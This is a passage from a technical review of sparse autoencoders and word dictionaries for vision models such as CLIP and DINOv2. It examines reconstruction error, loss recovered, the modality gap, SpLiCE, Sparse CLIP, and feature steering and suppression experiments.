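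Joseph and colleagues describe applying a softmax to the dot product or cosine and don't mention a temperature. It is plausible that their code left it out, but the description doesn't prove this. The feed-forward results can't come from the same calculation. Unscaled cosines lie between −1 and 1, so a loss over 1,000 classes has to be between 4.91 and 8.91. The clean loss of 3.412 and the zero-run loss of 16.305 are both outside this range.

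Near-uniform predictions may not fully explain the perfect scores. The gap between the clean and zero runs is 0.146, so a rise of just 0.001 would lower the score to 99.3%, but no layer shows even that. The table also lists what appears to be the cosine similarity between the model's final outputs with and without the SAE, which is 1.0 at every layer. In the feed-forward experiments, where the SAE replaced only one component of the residual stream, this value was as low as 0.897. It would be surprising if replacing the entire residual stream with a rougher approximation had no visible effect. The approximation may never have reached the rest of the network in these runs, though a formatting or rounding problem could produce the same values. Either way, the TopK scores are not good evidence that the error is harmless.

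### When the reconstruction lowers the loss

The loss recovered can also exceed 100%. The early SAE on CLIP's class token lowered the model's loss on ImageNet even though it explained only 86% of the variance.

For a small error, the loss after substitution is approximately

$$L(x - e) \approx L(x) - g \cdot e$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation. The loss falls if the error points in a direction that was raising it. This will happen by chance for some images. For the average loss to fall, there has to be something systematic about the error.

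One proposed explanation for the improvement is denoising. CLIP learned from hundreds of millions of varied images and captions, so its activations may contain information that helps match captions in general but interferes with choosing among ImageNet's classes. If an SAE trained on ImageNet leaves this information in the error, substituting the SAE's reconstruction for the activations removes it. The improvement should then shrink or disappear on images and captions like those CLIP was trained on, where that information is useful.

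A second proposal is that the SAE's random errors might push apart CLIP's vectors for similar classes, which are close together. ImageNet has many such classes, including 118 kinds of dog. This proposal seems weaker to me than denoising, since a random error is as likely to move a terrier's vector towards the wrong breed as towards the right one.

A simpler possibility is that the model becomes less confident. Cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so reducing an overconfident model's confidence can lower the loss without correcting any predictions. For example, a two-class model that is right 70% of the time has a loss of $-0.7 \ln 0.99 - 0.3 \ln 0.01 \approx 1.39$ if it always gives its choice a probability of 99%. If it makes the same choices with a probability of 80%, the loss is 0.64. Researchers could separate this effect from denoising by reporting accuracy, or by refitting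 the temperature for both runs before comparing their losses.

Some evaluations cap scores at 100%. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* uses the same kind of ratio to measure the faithfulness of a circuit, a small set of connected nodes, but replaces the loss with the model's score for the target class. It caps the ratio at 1 because a higher value would mean that the circuit departs from the model's behaviour. On 1,500 ImageNet images, the best method's average faithfulness across circuit sizes was 94.1% for the ViT trained on labels, 85.1% for DINOv2 and 82.3% for CLIP. These figures don't show that features are sufficient without the error, because a circuit can include error nodes.

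### Accuracy with the reconstruction in place

Accuracy avoids the problems with temperature and confidence. Lim and colleagues replaced the output of CLIP-B/16's second-to-last layer with PatchSAE's reconstruction and classified ImageNet images by comparing them with text descriptions of the classes. Accuracy fell from 68.25% to 64.82%. With every feature switched off, accuracy was 0.1%, the same as random guessing.

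This is a recovery of 95% on the scale of the loss-recovered formula. It also means that at least 5% of the images CLIP had classified correctly were now misclassified, and possibly more if the substitution also corrected some of CLIP's mistakes. So the part that PatchSAE misses matters for classification, but the features contain most of the information needed for it.

We can learn much less about the patches from this result. CLIP's output comes from the class token, and PatchSAE's reconstruction enters with only one layer left to run, so errors in the patch tokens can affect the output only through that layer's attention step. After the final layer, a researcher could set every patch token to zero without changing CLIP's output. Classification can also succeed without some details of the image. If the reconstruction lost which way a hen was facing, or where in the frame it stood, "hen"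 would still be the right label.

### Classifiers on feature strengths under distribution shift

Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, tested whether SAE features still support classification when the images change. They trained SAEs on the final image vectors of DINOv2, CLIP and ResNet, a CNN trained only on ImageNet. They then used ordinary ImageNet photographs to train one linear classifier on the original vectors and another on the SAE's codes (lists of feature strengths). The test sets use ImageNet classes but contain new photographs (V2), sketches, natural images chosen because they fool classifiers (A), and artistic renditions such as paintings and cartoons (R). The figures are percentages of correct answers.

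| Test set | DINOv2 | DINOv2, SAE codes | CLIP | CLIP, SAE codes | ResNet | ResNet, SAE codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 83.23 | 83.84 | 79.67 | 81.85 | 80.14 | 78.28 |
| V2 | 75.00 | 75.46 | 70.16 | 72.54 | 68.61 | 66.38 |
| Sketch | 62.18 | 63.38 | 53.50 | 53.83 | 28.75 | 25.37 |
| A | 58.19 | 61.83 | 42.07 | 39.56 | 5.00 | 2.61 |
| R | 75.15 | 66.31 | 57.54 | 55.77 | 27.34 | 23.21 |

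Olson and colleagues' results on shifted data are mixed, although they conclude that SAE features improve generalisation to it. Accuracy is higher with the SAE codes in five of the twelve comparisons and lower in seven. Averaged over the four shifted sets, accuracy falls by 0.9 points for DINOv2, 0.4 for CLIP and 3.0 for ResNet. The largest single change is DINOv2's drop of 8.8 points on artistic renditions. An SAE trained on photographs may have few features for paintings and cartoons, although DINOv2's small gain on sketches doesn't fit this explanation very well.

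ResNet did worse with the codes on all five sets, including ordinary ImageNet images. Olson and colleagues attribute this to a less general representation, since ResNet was trained only on ImageNet. They also found its vectors so specific to ImageNet that autoencoding them was trivial. If that is right, ResNet is another case where a good reconstruction didn't preserve what the classifier needed.

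The improvements for DINOv2 and CLIP don't show that the reconstruction error was useless, because the classifier was trained on the codes, not the reconstruction. As with the DINOv2 probes, a linear classifier's score for a reconstruction is a weighted sum of the codes, plus a constant. A linear classifier on the codes can use any weights, so it can match every linear classifier on the reconstruction and can also compute scores that they can't. It also benefits from the encoder's nonlinearity, which can make classes easier to separate even when some information is lost. Sparsity seems to help too, since SAEs trained with no L1 penalty gave about the same accuracy as the original vectors. Olson and colleagues add that more tuning might have raised the baselines.

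*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes SAEs for language models whose encoders stayed frozen at random values. One explained 61% of the variance, and another, with a different kind of random encoder, explained none (−1.7%). Probes that used only the single best feature for each task scored 0.635 on the first SAE and 0.652 on the second. With five features, they scored 0.747 and 0.720. In language models, at least, an SAE that reconstructs nothing can therefore do about as well on this kind of test as one that explains most of the variance. If the same is true of vision models, probe accuracy on the codes is a poor guide to what is in the error.

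### Segmentation and depth

Tasks that need an answer for every patch would be a harder test. In segmentation, a linear head gives each patch token a score for each category. Let $w_a$ and $w_b$ be the weights for the category $a$ that the head chooses from the original token and for a rival $b$. Since $\hat{x} = x - e$, the rival overtakes $a$ on the reconstructed token when

$$(w_a - w_b) \cdot e > (w_a - w_b) \cdot x$$

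The right-hand side is the original margin between the two categories. A large error has no effect on this margin if it is perpendicular to $w_a - w_b$, but even a small error can change the answer where the margin is narrow, as it often is along the edge of an object. The predictions are not averaged into a single label for the image, so lost boundaries would affect the score.

Published scores of this kind for SAE reconstructions seem scarce. Ro and colleagues measured segmentation after removing groups of features, but they left the full error in the tokens. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a linear segmentation head on DINOv2's original patch tokens that reaches an average overlap of 35.1% between predicted and true regions on ADE20K. Running the same head on the reconstructed tokens would directly measure what the dictionary loses,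 and it would require no training beyond the SAE itself.

*Motion Beyond Pixels* (2026) runs a similar test on a variational autoencoder, which has no sparse dictionary. It compresses DINO features, then runs depth estimation and segmentation on the reconstructions. In scenes of robots handling objects, the depth maps keep the spatial layout and the segmentation maps have fairly clear object boundaries. However, the evidence consists of example pictures, where a loss of a few percentage points would be hard to see. For SAEs, the test would need scores on the original tokens, the reconstructed tokens and a mean-activation baseline, ideally with separate scores for object boundaries and small objects.

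## What do sparse decompositions of CLIP's shared image and text space capture and leave out?

Most of the SAEs described so far reconstruct activations inside an image encoder. CLIP's output vectors for images lie in the same space as its vectors for text, so a researcher can compare the vector for a photograph directly with the vector for the word "dog". The dictionary can therefore consist of word vectors, which gives every entry a name from the start. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) contrasts a fixed dictionary of this kind with a learned one. A learned dictionary can adapt to the image vectors, but someone has to work out what its entries mean. Because the word dictionary is fixed, whatever its words fail to express ends up in the error.

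### The modality gap

CLIP's image vectors and text vectors occupy separate regions of the shared space, a separation called the modality gap. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, measured it on photographs and captions from COCO. The average cosine similarity is about 0.3 between two random photographs or two random captions, but close to zero between a random photograph and a random caption.

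CLIP vectors have length one here, so the average cosine between random image vectors equals the squared length of their mean, and the same holds for text vectors. Both means have a squared length of about 0.3, and they are nearly at right angles to each other. Roughly 30% of an image vector's squared length therefore comes from a component that all images share.

CLIP's training gives the model little reason to remove this component. Write an image vector as $\mu_I + a$ and the $j$-th caption's vector as $\mu_T + b_j$, where $\mu_I$ and $\mu_T$ are the two means. Their similarity is

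$$(\mu_I + a)\cdot(\mu_T + b_j) = \mu_I\cdot\mu_T + a\cdot\mu_T + \mu_I\cdot b_j + a\cdot b_j$$

The first two terms are the same for every caption, so they don't affect which caption fits the image best. The third has no effect either if $\mu_I$ is at right angles to the differences between captions. The two means can then stay far apart while the model still matches images to captions well. *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* (2026) notes that the gap exists before training and that the usual contrastive loss preserves it. The paper also presents a training method that closes the gap, so a shared space can exist without one.

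The gap is a serious obstacle for a word dictionary. If single words behave like captions, every word vector has a component of about $\sqrt{0.3} \approx 0.55$ along the mean text direction, while an average image vector has almost none. Each word added with a positive weight increases this component, so other words can't cancel it.

### How SpLiCE describes an image with words

Much of the later work on word dictionaries for CLIP builds on Bhalla and colleagues' method, SpLiCE. Earlier researchers had written CLIP's image vectors as sparse sums of concepts chosen for a particular classification task. SpLiCE uses one general vocabulary for any image and needs no training.

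The vocabulary comes from the captions of LAION-400M, a large collection of images and text from the web. Bhalla and colleagues filtered out sexual and other unsafe content, then took the 10,000 most common single words and the 5,000 most common two-word phrases. They pruned the list so that no two entries had a cosine similarity above 0.9, and dropped any phrase whose vector was almost the same as the average of its two words' vectors.

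To deal with the modality gap, they subtract the mean image vector, estimated on COCO, from each image vector and the mean word vector from each word vector, then rescale everything to length one. Subtracting the mean could have discarded information about the images, so they described the mean image vector in words. The result was "flickr", "posed", "pics", "angle view" and "last post", which mostly indicate that something is a photograph on the internet. Bangachev and colleagues found that the same two steps consistently make different models' representations more alike, which supports treating the mean as a quirk of each encoder.

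With $z$ for the centred image vector and $C$ for the matrix of centred word vectors, SpLiCE finds the word weights $w$ by solving

$$\min_{w \ge 0}\; \|Cw - z\|_2^2 + 2\lambda\|w\|_1$$

This is the loss of an L1-trained SAE with a fixed decoder. A solver, rather than a trained encoder, finds the best weights for each image separately. Bhalla and colleagues exclude negative weights because "minus tiger" doesn't mean anything. They then add the mean image vector back to $Cw$ and rescale the result to length one to get an approximation that can replace the original vector.

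The L1 penalty shrinks strong weights and drops weak ones, as it does in an SAE. Suppose the directions for "dog", "grass" and "leash" are at right angles to each other, and the image vector $z$ has components $(0.8, 0.566, 0.2)$ along them. With $\lambda = 0.25$, the solution is $w = (0.8 - 0.25,\ 0.566 - 0.25,\ 0) = (0.55, 0.316, 0)$. Rescaling to length one repairs most of the shrinkage, and the cosine with the original is 0.976. But the weight on "leash" is zero, even though the word is in the vocabulary. Bhalla and colleagues report penalties of around 0.2 to 0.3 for most datasets. If those values are the $\lambda$ in the formula, SpLiCE drops noticeable components.

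The resulting descriptions contain 5 to 20 words and are often informative. SpLiCE describes ImageNet's curly-coated retrievers as a mixture of "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog". Its description of monarch butterflies includes "lilac flowers", and Bhalla and colleagues found purple flowers in nearly half of the monarch photographs in the validation set. In a user study, people rated SpLiCE's descriptions as more relevant to the images than those of two other concept-based methods.

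### Number of words, similarity and accuracy

Using more words brings the approximation closer to the original vector. Bhalla and colleagues tested how the approximation affects zero-shot classification, in which CLIP picks the class whose text vector is most similar to the image vector. With 20 to 35 words per image, accuracy fell from 90% to 86% on Caltech101 and from 92% to 83% on VOC 2007, two object datasets. It fell by one point on SUN397, a dataset of scenes, and stayed at 96% on STL10, which has only ten classes. With 512 words, the same as the number of dimensions in CLIP's vector, SpLiCE matched the original vector's 55.2% accuracy on ImageNet.

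Later measurements are less favourable. In *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026) ran SpLiCE on CLIP-B/32 and found that ImageNet accuracy dropped from 61.9% to 42.9%, while the share of COCO images whose top-ranked caption was correct dropped from 51.9% to 32.3%. ImageNet is hard for SpLiCE's vocabulary because many of its classes are species and breeds, such as the red-breasted merganser, that one or two common words can't identify. ImageNet accuracy rose significantly when Bhalla and colleagues added the class names to the vocabulary.

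The cosine similarity between SpLiCE's approximation and the original vector is surprisingly low. Bhalla and colleagues compared the word dictionary with 15,000 random directions and with dictionaries they learned from COCO. The word dictionary performed much better than either in zero-shot classification, but often reproduced the vector no better than the random directions did. Some of the similarity also comes from the shared mean, which alone has an average cosine similarity of about 0.55 with an image vector.

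### What a word dictionary can't express

Bhalla and colleagues explain the low similarity by dividing CLIP's vector into semantic content, which words capture, and non-semantic "noise", such as camera orientation and lighting. If they are right, much of the error could be visual detail that captions rarely mention. But they didn't examine the error itself, and some of their examples don't fit neatly into this division. SpLiCE assigned "macro shot" to one photograph and "blackandwhite bw" to another, so words can express some camera and lighting details. In the retriever example, "poodle" seems to stand for the texture of the coat.

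Another explanation is that CLIP represents the same concept with different directions for images and for text. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, trained one SAE on image vectors and another on text vectors, then looked for pairs of features that were active on matching images and captions. An image feature and a text feature for baseball had a correlation of 0.67, but the cosine between their directions was only 0.58. For policemen, the cosine was 0.50. In all four models they tested, the directions typically differed even among pairs with correlations of at least 0.8.

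If the image direction for baseball has a cosine of 0.58 with the text direction, the text direction can reproduce at most $0.58^2 \approx 34\%$ of its squared length. The other 66% would go into the error, even though "baseball" is the right word. Zero-shot accuracy might barely drop, since the classifier compares the image with text vectors. This would produce the same pattern of fairly good accuracy and poor similarity, even if the error contained no information about camera angle or lighting.

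The size of the effect is uncertain because two SAEs trained on the same data can find different directions, so some of the mismatch between image and text features may come from training. Using the same method to match two image SAEs trained with different random seeds would show how much. I think the mismatch is still a strong reason not to treat SpLiCE's error as a measure of non-semantic content.

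Whatever the geometry of the space, a sum of words has no word order, so "dog", "man" and "chasing" can't specify who is chasing whom. The sum could include words for an object and a place in the frame, but it wouldn't connect the two. CLIP itself may not represent such relations well, in which case SpLiCE loses little by omitting them.

Negation is also a problem, since Bhalla and colleagues found that the CLIP embeddings of a word and the same word with "not" in front have an average cosine similarity of 0.87, or 0.61 after centring. The embeddings of antonyms don't point in opposite directions either. Allowing negative weights made the reconstructions slightly more similar to the original embeddings, but it made the descriptions less relevant, because the words with negative weights often named things that weren't in the picture. The descriptions also consist mostly of nouns. Bhalla and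 colleagues suggest that a noun often implies its adjectives, as "lemon" implies yellow, but the noun alone doesn't distinguish an ordinary lemon from an unusual one.

Peirone and colleagues address the gap with GRACE, which approximates the image vector without trying to reproduce it exactly. It scores every word by its cosine with the image, and a small network lowers the scores of irrelevant words. A learned rotation then moves the weighted sum of words towards the region of the image vectors without changing the angles between words. GRACE is trained so that each approximation is closer to its own image vector than to those of other images, and so that the similarities between approximations match those between the originals. On ImageNet, GRACE reached 48.0%, about five points more than SpLiCE but still 14 points less than the original vectors. So handling the gap better recovers some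 of what SpLiCE loses, though GRACE also used a vocabulary from ImageNet captions, which probably helped.

### Learned features for images and text together

An SAE learns its own directions, so it could in principle learn a single feature for dogs in both photographs and captions. *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces* (Papadimitriou, Su et al., 2025) tested this on CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2, another image-text model, using 600,000 image and caption vectors from COCO.

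They first compared five ways of learning a dictionary: four kinds of SAE, and Semi-NMF, an older matrix factorisation method with non-negative feature strengths. With the same number of active features, the SAEs explained more variance than Semi-NMF in all four models. BatchTopK was slightly better than the other SAEs, so they used it for the rest of the study.

To see whether the features were reproducible, they trained five SAEs with 4,096 features on SigLIP 2, changing only the random seed. They paired up the features of two dictionaries so as to make the paired directions as similar as possible, and took the average similarity. It was only 0.16. However, 512 features accounted for about 99% of the total feature strength, and among these the average similarity was 0.92. If the full comparison matched those 512 equally well, the other 3,584 features had an average similarity of just

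$$\frac{4096 \times 0.16 - 512 \times 0.92}{3584} \approx 0.05$$

Some of these weak features still had clear meanings, such as yaks or Valentine's Day hearts. The random seed may therefore affect whether an SAE has a feature for something that rare and whether the information ends up in the error.

Papadimitriou and colleagues then calculated a modality score for each feature by dividing its average strength on images by the sum of its average strengths on images and on text. A feature active only on images scores 1, one active only on text scores 0, and one equally strong on both scores 0.5. In all four models, the scores cluster at 0 and 1. When features are weighted by strength, almost all of the reconstruction comes from those active on a single modality.

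These features don't only encode whether the input is an image or a text. When Papadimitriou and colleagues projected image and text vectors onto each feature's direction, many of the projections separated the two little better than guessing, especially in CLIP and AIMv2. They explain that such a feature can still be active on only one type of input because of the SAE's sparsity rule, which keeps only the strongest features. Suppose a "dog" feature's score ranges from 0.10 to 0.28 on images and from 0.14 to 0.32 on captions, and it takes about 0.30 to be among the strongest. The two ranges mostly overlap, but the feature is active only on captions. Other features then have to represent the small amount of "dog" in the image vectors, or it stays in the reconstruction error.

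To find image and text features that belong together, they defined a bridge score. With $z_i$ for the strength of feature $i$ on an image, $z'_j$ for the strength of feature $j$ on its caption, and $d_i$ and $d_j$ for their directions, the score is

$$B_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\big[z_i\, z'_j\big]\,(d_i \cdot d_j)$$

The score is high when the two features are often active on matching pairs and also point in similar directions. For example, an image feature for surfboards links to several text features for different descriptions of surfing. But if two features are active on nearly everything, their activations have a large average product even if the features are unrelated. The correlation that Lee and colleagues use avoids this problem.

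Bangachev and colleagues report that sparse codes are often more alike across images and text than the original vectors are. This is compatible with the findings above, because Bangachev and colleagues trained a separate SAE on each set of vectors and compared which items were similar to which, so it didn't matter whether an image and its caption activated the same feature.

### Does the gap add to the error?

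The gap between image and text vectors can make an SAE's reconstruction look better. Suppose half of the vectors are images and half are text, with means as far apart as Bhalla and colleagues found. The distance between the means then accounts for $0.3/2 = 0.15$ of the vectors' squared length, and the total variance is 0.85. About 18% of the variance lies along one direction, which only distinguishes images from text. This could lower an FVU of 0.20 to about 0.165. The direction is a mild version of the dominant one that Delisle and Tan found in DINOv2.

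The gap can also increase the error if the SAE has to use one feature for two directions. Let $\rho$ be the cosine between the image direction and the text direction of a concept. The best compromise is the direction halfway between them, whose squared cosine with each is $(1+\rho)/2$. The share of the squared length that it misses is

$$1 - \frac{1+\rho}{2} = \frac{1-\rho}{2}$$

For baseball, where $\rho = 0.58$, this is 21%. Lee and colleagues proved that an SAE with enough features avoids this error by learning both directions separately, which explains why so many features activate for only one modality. They also proved that, in a simplified SAE with one concept, two existing methods of aligning images and text during training cause this error once the alignment term is strong enough.

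*Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders* (Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli, 2026) trains a sparse autoencoder on matching image-caption pairs and adds the penalty $\sum_i \sqrt{z_i^2 + z_i'^2}$ to the loss, where $z_i$ and $z_i'$ are feature $i$'s activations on the two inputs. If an image and its caption each activate one feature with strength 1, the penalty is $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ when they share the feature and 2 when they don't. Training also masks the same random selection of features for both inputs, which encourages the image and caption to activate the same features.

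Kaushik and colleagues measured alignment between images and text by classifying images using only the feature strengths. For CLIP-B/16 with 32 active features, an ordinary TopK SAE reached 30.3% accuracy on ImageNet and their full method reached 37.3%, compared with 68.6% for CLIP's original vectors. BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs did worse, at 17.8% and 18.5%. Accuracy falls much less when each vector is replaced with its reconstruction, but these larger drops don't measure what the reconstruction error contains. Even when both reconstructions are perfect, the codes don't match if the image activates one "dog" feature and the text activates another.

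Kaushik and colleagues also proved that any dictionary split by modality has a better-aligned alternative that uses at most one more active feature per input. But the alternative adds an entry for every training pair, so it could align the pairs without learning any general concepts.

Lee and colleagues compared the alternatives on CLIP-B/32, using the same total number of parameters for each. Their own method trains separate SAEs for images and text, then renumbers the text features so that each one lines up with the image feature it correlates with most strongly overall. The renumbering doesn't change any direction, so it can't affect the reconstruction. The other alignment method, "Iso-Energy", rewards similar codes for images and their captions. The errors below are mean squared errors, and the other figures are percentages. Retrieval is how often the first result is correct.

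| Method | Error, COCO | Image to caption | Caption to image | Error, ImageNet | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared SAE | 0.090 | 6.1 | 3.4 | 0.118 | 15.7 |
| Shared, Iso-Energy | 0.091 | 4.7 | 2.7 | 0.118 | 13.0 |
| Shared, group-sparse penalty | 0.105 | 7.1 | 4.3 | 0.134 | 26.6 |
| Separate SAEs | 0.089 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.116 | 0.1 |
| Separate SAEs, matched afterwards | 0.089 | 16.0 | 11.4 | 0.116 | 25.1 |

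Separating the modalities lowers an ordinary SAE's error by only 1% to 2%, so the gap between image and text embeddings explains very little of that error. The gap adds little because the SAE already uses mostly separate features for images and text. Forcing them to share features with the group-sparse penalty raises the error by about 17% on COCO and 14% on ImageNet. Something other than the gap must therefore explain what a learned dictionary misses in an image, though the gap may be a major cause of a word dictionary's error.

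*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) gets more shared features without an alignment penalty. Its SAE uses matching pursuit, which picks one feature at a time, subtracts its contribution and picks the next feature to fit what remains. An image of a zebra and a caption about a zebra may first activate features specific to their own modality, then both activate a shared "zebra" feature. Across CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2, many of its features had modality scores near 0.5. This may be because the first features mostly account for the modality gap, which leaves image and text remainders that are easier to compare.

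### Building sparsity into CLIP's training

In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) train a new CLIP model instead of approximating the vectors of a finished one. They make the last layer's output 72 times as wide, with 55,296 numbers, and apply a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. They keep CLIP's contrastive training loss and use no decoder.

Qin and colleagues justify the design by a known equivalence between non-negative contrastive learning and a form of matrix factorisation. A more intuitive reason for the sparsity is that vectors without negative numbers can't have a negative similarity, so an image and an unrelated caption can reach a similarity of zero only if they share no active features. Matching pairs must share some active features to be similar at all. Most features respond to both images and text, and this was already true after 1% of the training. But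 a feature's meaning can keep changing, as with one that first represented goatees, then Ryan Gosling and finally David Beckham.

Qin and colleagues trained two sparse versions of CLIP-L/14 and a dense one on 2.2 billion image-text pairs. They also tested one of the Prisma SAEs for a smaller CLIP model by classifying images from its reconstructions. The figures are percentages, and each average covers six datasets.

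| Model | ImageNet | Average, general | Average, fine-grained | Image to caption | Caption to image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-L/14, dense | 78.0 | 75.1 | 80.4 | 62.7 | 45.5 |
| Sparse CLIP | 77.1 | 75.6 | 81.0 | 59.9 | 43.7 |
| Sparse CLIP, sparser version | 77.0 | 75.1 | 79.9 | 57.0 | 41.8 |
| CLIP-B/32, dense | 68.8 | 57.5 | 71.1 | – | – |
| CLIP-B/32, SAE reconstruction | 67.5 | 56.6 | 69.5 | – | – |

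Qin and colleagues conclude that interpretability doesn't have to reduce accuracy, and for classification the losses are small. But the improvement in the general average depends on ImageNet-A, a set of natural images that fool classifiers. Sparse CLIP gained 4.1 points on it, and without it the average would be about 0.2 points below the dense model's. On ImageNet, Sparse CLIP loses 0.9 points and the SAE loses 1.3. The SAE comparison involves a different model, and the SAE was trained only on ImageNet, so it isn't a close test of the two approaches. An SAE trained on the dense CLIP-L/14 would have been a better comparison.

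Sparse CLIP is sparse mainly relative to its width. On a sample of 800,000 web images, its two versions averaged 386 and 281 active features per image. The Prisma SAE averaged about 1,008, but SpLiCE describes an image with about 20 words and many TopK SAEs use 32 features. Sparse CLIP's features were somewhat more coherent than the Prisma SAE's. Images that activate the same feature had an average similarity of 0.557 for the sparser version and 0.509 for the Prisma SAE, compared with 0.422 for random images.

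Sparse CLIP can leave things out even though it has no decoder and therefore no reconstruction error. Its retrieval results are worse than the dense model's, and they get worse as the model becomes sparser. Qin and colleagues suspect that Sparse CLIP concentrates on the main subject of an image, while COCO's captions often mention several things. It is better than the dense model at classifying single objects inside bounding boxes (55.5% compared with 53.3%), which fits this explanation. A researcher could look for missing objects in an SAE's error vector, but the only way to find out what Sparse CLIP leaves out is to compare it with a dense model on tasks that need the detail.

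## Can vision models be steered with dictionary features that reconstruct them imperfectly?

Researchers steer a vision model by changing a feature's strength partway through the network and letting the remaining layers run as usual. A dictionary that misses a fifth of the variance can still work for this, because researchers can add the change to the original activation instead of replacing the activation with its reconstruction. But this leaves everything the dictionary missed in the activation, including any trace of the property they wanted to remove.

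### Two ways to edit an activation

Suppose a researcher multiplies the strength $f_k$ of feature $k$ by a factor $\gamma$. The obvious method is to decode the edited strengths and pass on the result:

$$x'_{\text{decoded}} = \hat{x} + (\gamma - 1)\,f_k\,d_k = x - e + (\gamma - 1)\,f_k\,d_k$$

This changes feature $k$, but it also deletes the reconstruction error $e$. Even with $\gamma = 1$, when the researcher has edited nothing, the model receives $\hat{x}$ instead of $x$ and its output may change. The alternative is to add only the difference that the edit makes:

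$$x'_{\text{kept}} = x + (\gamma - 1)\,f_k\,d_k$$

Now $\gamma = 1$ leaves the activation unchanged. Gu and colleagues chose this form for their edited images to keep SAE errors separate from the intended change. Adding the original error back after decoding, as Stevens and colleagues do, gives the same result.

In the earlier toy example, the activation was $(2, 2, 1)$. The SAE kept only the "dog" feature, with strength 2.8, and left the fur texture in the error. Halving the dog feature by the first method gives $(0.84, 1.12, 0)$, which loses the fur texture. The second method gives $(1.16, 0.88, 1)$, which keeps it.

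When steering keeps the SAE's reconstruction error, the SAE contributes only a direction and a strength, so a poor reconstruction does less damage. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested this in one case on an image generator. They degraded a dictionary until its explained variance fell from 78% to 47%, and the intervention still worked as well as before when they kept the error.

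But keeping the error also limits what an edit can remove. For a linear classifier with weights $w$, and $\hat{x}'$ for the decoded edit, the score after the edit is

$$w \cdot x'_{\text{kept}} = w \cdot \hat{x}' + w \cdot e$$

The last term is the same for every $\gamma$. Suppose a dog classifier has weights $(0.48, 0.64, 0.6)$, so it relies mostly on the dog feature and partly on fur. Its score on the toy activation is 2.84. Removing the dog feature completely leaves a score of 0.6, about 21% of the original, all of it from the error. If a suppression experiment has only a small effect, the researcher may have chosen the wrong features, or the error may contain the rest of the property.

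Shrinkage makes L1-trained SAEs underestimate a feature's strength by $\lambda/2$, so setting the feature to zero also leaves that much of it in the activation. A negative $\gamma$ could remove the rest, but the researcher would have to know how negative to make it.

Multiplying a feature's strength $f_k$ can't switch on an inactive feature, because $f_k$ is zero. A researcher can instead set the strength to a chosen value $s$, which adds $(s - f_k)\,d_k$ to the activation.

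### How many features can steer CLIP

Joseph and colleagues measured how precisely individual features control CLIP's output. They set one feature to strength $s$ on all patches and let CLIP assign probabilities to a vocabulary of 5,000 words. With $P_i(v)$ for the probability of word $v$ on image $i$ before the edit and $\tilde{P}_i(v)$ for the probability after it, the steerability of feature $f$ is in effect

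$$S_f = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{I}|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{I}} \sum_v \big(\tilde{P}_i(v) - P_i(v)\big)^2$$

If the edit spreads all the probability equally over $n$ new words, the score is $n \times (1/n)^2 = 1/n$. A feature that always produces the same word scores close to 1. Joseph and colleagues call a feature steerable if it scores above 0.10, which corresponds to fewer than ten equally likely words.

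Of 12,000 features tested from the 49,152 in an L1-trained SAE at layer 11, 1,322 (11%) were steerable at a strength of 150, and about 100 were "perfectly" steerable. One feature pushed all the probability onto "dragon". Another, labelled "apache", spread it over helicopter-related words such as "aircraft" and "rescue". The score doesn't account for meaning, so a feature that promoted "carrot" and "organization" equally would score as high as one that promoted two synonyms.

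Joseph and colleagues also compared steering a quarter of the features at this layer with steering a quarter of CLIP's own neurons. The features reached about 550 of the 5,000 words (11%), and the neurons reached about 50 (1%). This is a practical advantage, but the dictionary reaches more words because it has far more directions to try. A quarter of the dictionary is 12,288 features, or about 22 for each word reached, while a quarter of the neurons is 192, or about four for each word. Testing 12,288 random directions would show how much the learned directions add.

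A strength of 150 also makes the image almost irrelevant. Joseph and colleagues chose it because larger values changed nothing further. Layer 11 is CLIP's last, so little more than a normalisation step and a linear map comes after the edit. As $s$ grows,

$$\text{LN}\big(x + (s - f_k)\,d_k\big) \;\to\; \text{LN}(d_k)$$

The normalisation fixes the size of the vector, so a large enough edit makes everything else in it negligible, including the reconstruction error. The steerability score at this strength therefore measures which words a feature's direction points towards. It doesn't show whether a moderate edit can change one property of an image and leave the others alone.

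### Suppressing hair colour and backgrounds

Suppression is a better test of that, because the rest of the image still matters. Joseph and colleagues used two datasets in which an irrelevant property misleads the classifier. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, blond hair misleads a classifier of gender. In Waterbirds, made by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds, the background misleads a classifier that tells water birds from land birds.

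For each layer, they found the features whose average activation was higher by at least a threshold $\tau$ when the misleading property was present, and set those features to zero. They chose $\tau$ on validation images under one of two rules. The strict rule maximised both overall accuracy and accuracy on the worst-performing group. The relaxed rule favoured the worst group and allowed accuracy elsewhere to fall by up to 4%. The table shows the best worst-group accuracy on the test images, as a percentage.

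| Dataset | Original CLIP | Features, strict | Features, relaxed | Neurons, strict | Neurons, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 77.78 | 81.11 | 86.67 | 78.89 | 80.56 |
| Waterbirds | 22.43 | 24.61 | 36.60 | 22.43 | 22.43 |

The strict improvements are small. CelebA's worst-group scores move in steps of 1/180, which suggests a group of 180 images, so the rise from 77.78% to 81.11% would mean six more images classified correctly. The Waterbirds scores fit a group of 642 images, which would make the improvement 14 images. Even after that improvement, CLIP misclassifies three-quarters of the Waterbirds group, while random guessing between the two classes would misclassify half.

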